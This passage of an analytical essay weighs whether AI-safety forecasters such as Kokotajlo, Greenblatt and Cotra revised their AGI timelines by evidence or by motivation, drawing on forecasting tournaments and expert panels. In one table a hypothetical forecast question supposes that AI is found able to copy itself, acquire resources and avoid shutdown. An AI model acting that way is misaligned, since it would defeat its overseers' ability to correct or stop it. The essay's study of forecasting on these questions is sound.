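Lifland set his automated-coder date later than the model's to allow for mistakes and unknown obstacles, but shortened the gap between that date and later milestones because the model left out AI's effect on chip production. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's forecast was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

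By November, according to the update described at the beginning, Kokotajlo and his co-authors all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. That forecast can't be added directly to the tables because it uses a different milestone. An AI might replace every programmer at a company and still lack the judgement to choose the company's research projects. Subtracting one median from another can also give a misleading estimate of the time between milestones. Greenblatt's medians for two successive milestones were about three and a half years apart, but he expected the second to follow about 1.75 years after the first if the first came before 2035. The long delays he thought possible at each stage add up and push the later median further out.

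Since August the group's forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Before then its members had not agreed on whether to allow for slowdowns. Leaving slowdowns out can only make a date earlier or keep it the same, so some of the August change may come from this assumption. The assumption also makes the forecasts harder to prove wrong, because if companies or governments slow AI down and no automated coder exists in 2029, the forecasters can fairly say that their condition was not met.

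### Greenblatt, Cotra, Wiblin and Ord

The test is easiest to apply to Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts, because he gave probabilities for one event by one date. At the start of 2025, he thought there was about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. After GPT-5, he lowered this to about 15%. In April 2026, he raised it to perhaps 26% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

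He revised his dates in 2025 partly because GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours, when he had thought AI might reach eight hours by that summer. He thought AI would have to do month-long tasks reliably before it could automate research. For that to happen by the start of 2028, time horizons would have to double every 96 days, and he expected them to double about every 170. He also thought pretraining was giving weaker returns than it used to. Even so, he regarded 2025 as evidence against the view that progress had flattened soon after GPT-4, and he cut his probability for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%.

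In 2026 several models in a row beat his expectations. He had also given AI agents large programming projects whose results a computer could easily check, and they completed what looked like three to twelve months of human work. He had predicted that AI could handle tasks of this kind about four times as long as METR's tasks, but the ratio seemed to be about twenty. He now expected companies to use much more computing power for pretraining and to get large returns from it, which reversed one of his reasons for pessimism.

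Greenblatt also listed evidence for later dates. AI still had poor judgement and did "a lot of stupid stuff" when he tried to automate research with it. He warned that his views were unstable and that he had moved towards later dates in the previous week. A reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked him why his median had moved about two years earlier when the trend in time horizons seemed to justify only six months. He replied that he now expected AI to speed up its own development more, and the trend to steepen earlier. That answer may be right, but it rests more on his judgement than on METR's chart.

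He has also argued against people who expect powerful AI sooner than he does. Anthropic had predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027. In November 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he put the chance of this at about 6% and said the prediction would probably be clearly wrong by mid-2027.

Ajeya Cotra's main revision in 2026 was towards faster progress, as critics would expect of someone worried about AI, but a new measurement prompted it. She had already found that her December 2024 predictions for the end of 2025 were somewhat too high for test scores and far too low for revenue. In January 2026 she predicted that the best AI would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66. Planned Obsolescence's *I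 underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), which Cotra wrote weeks after her prediction, raised her year-end figure to more than 100 hours.

She did not raise her estimate of the chance that AI would do all AI research by the end of 2026. In January she had put it at 10%, which some forecasters told her seemed high, including people who generally expected AI sooner than she did. After Opus 4.6 she again thought 10% was about right, and said that full automation was much likelier within three to five years. Greenblatt reported that her median for a related milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020, was early 2030. That is about twenty years earlier than the median in her 2020 report, though the milestones differ and most of the change came before 2026.

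Rob Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and encourages people to work on AI risk. The nonprofit would recruit more easily if everyone thought AGI was close, yet early in 2026 he published *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a long explanation of why forecasts had moved later. He called it perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published", because programmers had begun to find AI agents useful just as he was finishing it (Wiblin, 2026).

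By July his own timelines were about a year shorter. In January he would have been shocked by fully automated AI research in 2027 and thought it plausible by 2029 or 2030. Now he thought it imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028. He also withdrew his argument that much of 2025's progress came from letting models compute for longer, which would soon make them more expensive than people. An analysis by Redwood Research had since found that the cost of AI on METR's tasks had stayed at about 3% of the cost of a human. Time horizons had kept doubling every four months, but he had expected this and did not count it as evidence for shorter timelines. He noted that AI still managed shops and cafés badly, and thought AGI might well take until the mid-2030s.

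Forecasts from other safety-focused people vary widely. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who works for the US government, wrote in March 2026 that timelines of one to four years were "consistent with existing trends". Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is about threats to humanity's survival, stresses the diminishing returns to scaling and favours wide ranges of dates. In February 2026, while excitement about AI agents was rising, METR published a model by its researcher Thomas Kwa that put 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, according to a list of METR's notes. That was later than Kokotajlo's median at the time.

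### Whether people without a cause moved too

People who were not safety advocates also changed their minds in the same months, which makes it more likely that the advocates' new dates reflected developments in AI rather than their own leanings. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer who does not campaign on AI risk, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought they would take a decade to work. Two months later he described them as a powerful alien tool that was shaking his profession. Wiblin thought his own move of about a year was typical of people who followed the subject closely.

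Forecasters in general made similar mistakes. A public survey by the organisation Sage asked people to predict AI's progress in 2025. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading companies by about half. *AI 2027* and Cotra had also overestimated test scores, and Cotra had underestimated revenue. Since a broader group made similar errors, we don't need an incentive peculiar to safety advocates to explain them, although the people who answer such surveys are probably more interested in AI than most.

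Forecasters who revise their dates when everyone else does may just be following fashion. The best evidence against that here is that several revised theirs early. In February 2025 Kokotajlo pushed his forecast to a later date, and in July Lifland and Jurkovic did the same, all before GPT-5 disappointed the public in August. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo also pushed their forecasts later that month, amid that disappointment, but Greenblatt said that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, which few disappointed people were saying.

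### The comparison with failed prophets

Critics can compare Kokotajlo, who moved his forecast from 2027 to 2030, to religious leaders who set a new date for the end of the world. Followers of the American preacher William Miller, for example, expected Christ to return by the spring of 1844, and when he did not, they settled on 22 October.

The comparison to doomsday prophets fits a forecaster who postpones only when the date has arrived, but Kokotajlo first postponed his almost two years before 2027 began. He and his co-authors acknowledged their uncertainty from the start, and Alexander's April 2025 announcement of the scenario, *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". They have also brought their dates forward again because of new measurements and paid people who found errors in their calculations, which prophets seldom do.

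The charge is partly right, because a forecaster who can always revise his dates may never have to admit that his whole approach was wrong. The new condition about technical feasibility makes that admission easier to avoid. Intermediate predictions, such as the test scores and revenues in *AI 2027*, are the best protection, because they can turn out wrong while AGI is still years away.

### Whether the moves fit the incentive account

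Forecasters with an interest in raising alarm should be quicker to move their dates earlier than later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI about two and a half years later, and Lifland moved his about three and a half years later. In April 2026 both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier. Even after a spring in which programmers marvelled at AI, both still expected AGI about a year or two later than they had when *AI 2027* was published, the opposite of what motivated reasoning would predict. The subsequent move to 2027 was large, but it came during an acceleration that METR's staff had measured from inside Anthropic.

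These forecasters postponed their dates in 2025, while Anthropic's valuation was rising steeply, so the timing does not fit a financial motive either. The postponement also brought them no favourable publicity, because newspapers treated it as a retreat and exaggerated its size.

A concern for reputation could still have produced much of this. Kokotajlo's group clearly knows that people are watching for revisions in both directions, and a forecaster who wanted to influence governments for many years would benefit from looking responsive to evidence. But that motive is a reason to follow the evidence, so it distorts the dates much less than a desire to cause alarm would.

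The more serious limitation is that every recent move was between dates that call for urgent action. Wiblin ended his first video by saying that even long timelines had become short, and after AI progress sped up he said that the benefits of slowing development were beginning to outweigh the harms. Someone who moves from 2028 to 2031 can keep the same job, donors and policies. None of these forecasters has had to decide whether to move from 2030 to 2060, which would threaten all three. A plateau lasting several years would test them much more than the disappointments of 2025 did.

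## Forecasters who fear catastrophe compared with those who do not

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt all fear an AI catastrophe, so their revisions cannot show how people without that fear would have responded to the same news. A few studies have asked worried and unworried forecasters the same questions. Most come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which has received millions of dollars from Coefficient Giving.

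### The 2022 tournament and its short-term questions

In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a four-month contest among 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly on questions about world affairs that would be settled within a year or two. The experts included AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity's survival. The institute rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

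The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about nuclear war and engineered diseases, but the gap was much wider for AI, and months of argument barely narrowed it.

Nobody can check those figures yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

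| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts, who were more worried, did so by less. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the same surge in language models drove all four, so it is safer to count them as roughly one test. The average probabilities, 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters, then favour the experts by about two and a half to one.

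It isn't clear that worry made the experts' AI forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters'. The experts also knew more about AI. Experts on green technology expected faster progress than the superforecasters did too, but their forecasts were less accurate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. A habit of expecting quick progress in one's own field could explain both results.

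Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The institute also found correlations close to zero between each person's accuracy and their estimates of the long-term danger to humanity. This is limited evidence about AI forecasting, because someone could forecast carbon capture well and AI badly. The institute's summary does not compare each person's accuracy on the AI questions alone with their fear of AI, which would be a proper test.

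Neither group has a strong forecasting record. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple formulas that predicted no change or extended recent trends, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen.

### What surveys can and cannot compare

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a public survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025, including programming scores and revenue. The survey shows how well a mostly worried group predicted these outcomes. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

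This group's forecasts were mostly accurate or too low, whereas they should have been too high if fear made people exaggerate progress. On a test of AI research skills where 1 is the level of a human expert, the median forecast was 1.1 and the best AI scored 1.13. On the FrontierMath problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were too low for ordinary computer use (60%, against a result of 72.6%) and hacking problems (62%, against 82%). Only the forecast for programming problems was clearly too high.

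The respondents did overestimate public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. People who worry about AI seem to have overestimated how many others would soon share their concern.

Epoch AI also compared people who expected the machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The second group scored slightly better on the AI tests, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.39). Epoch AI did not compare worried respondents with unworried ones, though about a hundred respondents must have put the danger at 10% or less.

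The AI Impacts survey of nearly 3,000 researchers was much larger, but its median date of 2047 cannot show whether the researchers who expected AI soonest were also the most afraid. That would require comparing each researcher's date with their estimate of the risk.

Even a strong correlation between expecting fast progress and fearing catastrophe would be little evidence of bias, because fast progress is itself a reason for fear. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% if AI progressed slowly to 2030, and 10% if by then it could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Two researchers who disagree only about the speed of progress could therefore give risk estimates that differ fivefold without either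 being biased. But the same correlation would appear if fear had led people to expect faster progress.

### Eight weeks of argument

After the 2022 tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying. Others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people to debate AI risk. It published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

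The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven worried participants were safety researchers and other people knowledgeable about AI. Staff at Coefficient Giving, which paid for the study, had recommended some of them. The participants debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

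At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. By the end this had fallen to 20%, while the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why their forecasts changed so little.

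Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after GPT-4 came out, and one of them went from 60% to 30%. These people became less alarmed just as their cause was attracting attention, whereas a campaigner exploiting the moment would do the opposite.

Rosenberg and colleagues published the forecasts under aliases, so participants had little to gain publicly from giving a high or low figure. The worried participants still gave far higher estimates than the sceptics, which is evidence against the idea that safety advocates privately expect much less danger than they claim. Motivated reasoning could still have influenced the forecasts, and the organisers knew the participants' identities.

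The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outdo humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the worried group gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics argued that killing everyone is very hard, that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, and that people would probably respond before it was too late.

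The institute also asked which events before 2030 would change participants' minds. The table gives each group's median estimates of the chance that each event would happen and the chance of existential catastrophe if it did.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
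| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Experts chosen by the worried group agree on a theoretical solution for making AI safe | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Yearly corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 12% | 10% | 5% | 0.05% |

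Of these events, a collapse in investment is the closest to a lasting wall. The worried group said it would cut their estimate from 25% to 10%. Nobody knows whether they would react as they forecast, but they put the figure in writing years in advance.

The METR question did the most to bring the two sides together, though only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that change would come from the worried side becoming slightly less worried if METR found nothing by 2030.

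Each group would respond mainly to its own side. If the safety researchers halved their estimates, the worried group would lower theirs too, but the median sceptic would not. Rosenberg and colleagues thought participants were probably trusting like-minded people to have noticed new evidence, rather than conforming, but could not tell which explanation was right.

Ordinary AI progress affected the forecasts much less. The median sceptic's estimate was 0.12% whether or not AI passed the study's milestone for programming, and faster economic growth in the United States would not have changed either group's median. The sceptics also gave AI a higher chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030 than the worried group did (20% against 10%). A sceptic could therefore acknowledge all the AI progress of 2026 and remain unworried without ignoring any evidence they had said would change their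 mind.

One reader of *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the shorter summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's study, thought the two sides had unequal incentives. He argued that safety advocates may be among the most important people in history if they are right, and that stories of salvation and damnation give people a sense of meaning. He thought a superforecaster would lose little by deciding that the risk was 2% or 3% instead of 0.1%.

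This accusation concerns a sense of importance, so examining people's finances cannot answer it. The writer allowed that superforecasters might be biased too. One possible bias is their habit of trusting precedent, which has earned them their reputation but works badly when something unprecedented happens. Another reader pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen, so the worried side would need long theoretical arguments even if its members had no special liking for them.

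### The expert panel in 2025 and 2026

The institute's largest comparison is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which since 2025 has regularly surveyed AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. Experts also disagreed widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

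For one of the panel's early results, the institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and reported the answers as if they were the experts' probabilities for each. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the question had instead asked what share of the panel would later say that each scenario had come closest.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress. She expects 60% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 5% to report it mistakenly if it does not. Her answer should be the share of the panel she expects to report rapid progress, which is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5% = 21.5%, well below the 30% chance she gives it. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings stood.

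The panel's forecasts of test scores are easier to check. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI's score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

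A reader of that post objected that the test set had only fifteen hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. Going from three to five is much less dramatic than reaching a five-year forecast within weeks. Still, the panel's forecast of 14% for 2026 amounted to about two problems, fewer than existing models had already solved between them.

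The next, more substantial check came from a survey in April and May 2026, in which panellists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, when the record was 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

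The institute asked panel members to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. As AI progress sped up, the average rating from experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026. The superforecasters had been the least worried about AI in 2022, but their rating rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's rating hardly changed.

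On some questions, superforecasters had come to expect faster AI progress or more harm than the experts did. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Both groups gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century. Assuming it does, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Superforecasters also gave a higher chance, 70% against 62%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. The membership of both groups has probably changed since 2022, so these results do not prove that individual forecasters changed their views.

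These figures don't separate panellists by how much they fear AI, although members have answered questions about both progress and catastrophe. The institute has said it wants to identify its most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other subjects. Until it does, the results show that a broad group of mostly cautious experts guessed too low, but not whether the more fearful members guessed better.

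### Whether opponents revised after the progress of 2026

Safety-focused forecasters moved their dates both earlier and later. Testing whether their opponents also responded to new evidence requires people who made a dated claim about AI's speed or limits before the acceleration and another after it. Of the five most prominent opponents in this dispute, only David Sacks and Yann LeCun did so. Sriram Krishnan and Gary Marcus made their best-known claims in August 2025, after GPT-5, and Ramez Naam's essay came once the acceleration had begun, so those statements show only what each man thought at the time.

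Sacks called AGI overhyped in 2025 and warned about superintelligence in 2026, but he still opposed regulation. His description of AI moved in the direction of the evidence, but he gave no probability or date for either claim, so nobody can say how far it moved. He may also have mentioned superintelligence only to make his warning more vivid.

LeCun did not revise his view, and in September 2026 he repeated the claim he had made at Meta that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. The claim is narrow enough that progress since he first made it has not refuted it. But even if he is right, language models could help researchers find an approach that does lead to human-level intelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic make that a serious possibility, so his claim is less reassuring than it might seem.

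Marcus's forecast of AGI eight to fifteen years from August 2025 can be checked, because it means AGI between 2033 and 2040. The events of 2026 do not contradict it. His range is earlier than the panel's median of 2050, so a famous sceptic may expect AGI sooner than the typical expert does, though the panel used a demanding definition of AGI that he may not share. Krishnan's dismissal of imminent AGI is harder to check because he did not say how soon "imminent" was.

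The 2025 survey gives some support to Naam's complaint that test scores are a poor guide to real work, because its respondents forecast the scores much more accurately than they forecast AI's effects on the world. But they also expected the combined annualised sales of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and sales reached $30.4 billion. Customers were evidently finding more uses for AI than the respondents had expected, although sales do not show whether AI does research as well as the forecasts imply.

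Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast for a living, while Sacks is an investor who argues about policy and is better compared with a campaigner such as Max Tegmark. Among forecasters who do not share Kokotajlo and Lifland's fears, the panel's superforecasters are the closest match, and they revised their forecasts promptly when the evidence changed. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that safety advocates revise their views and their opponents do not.
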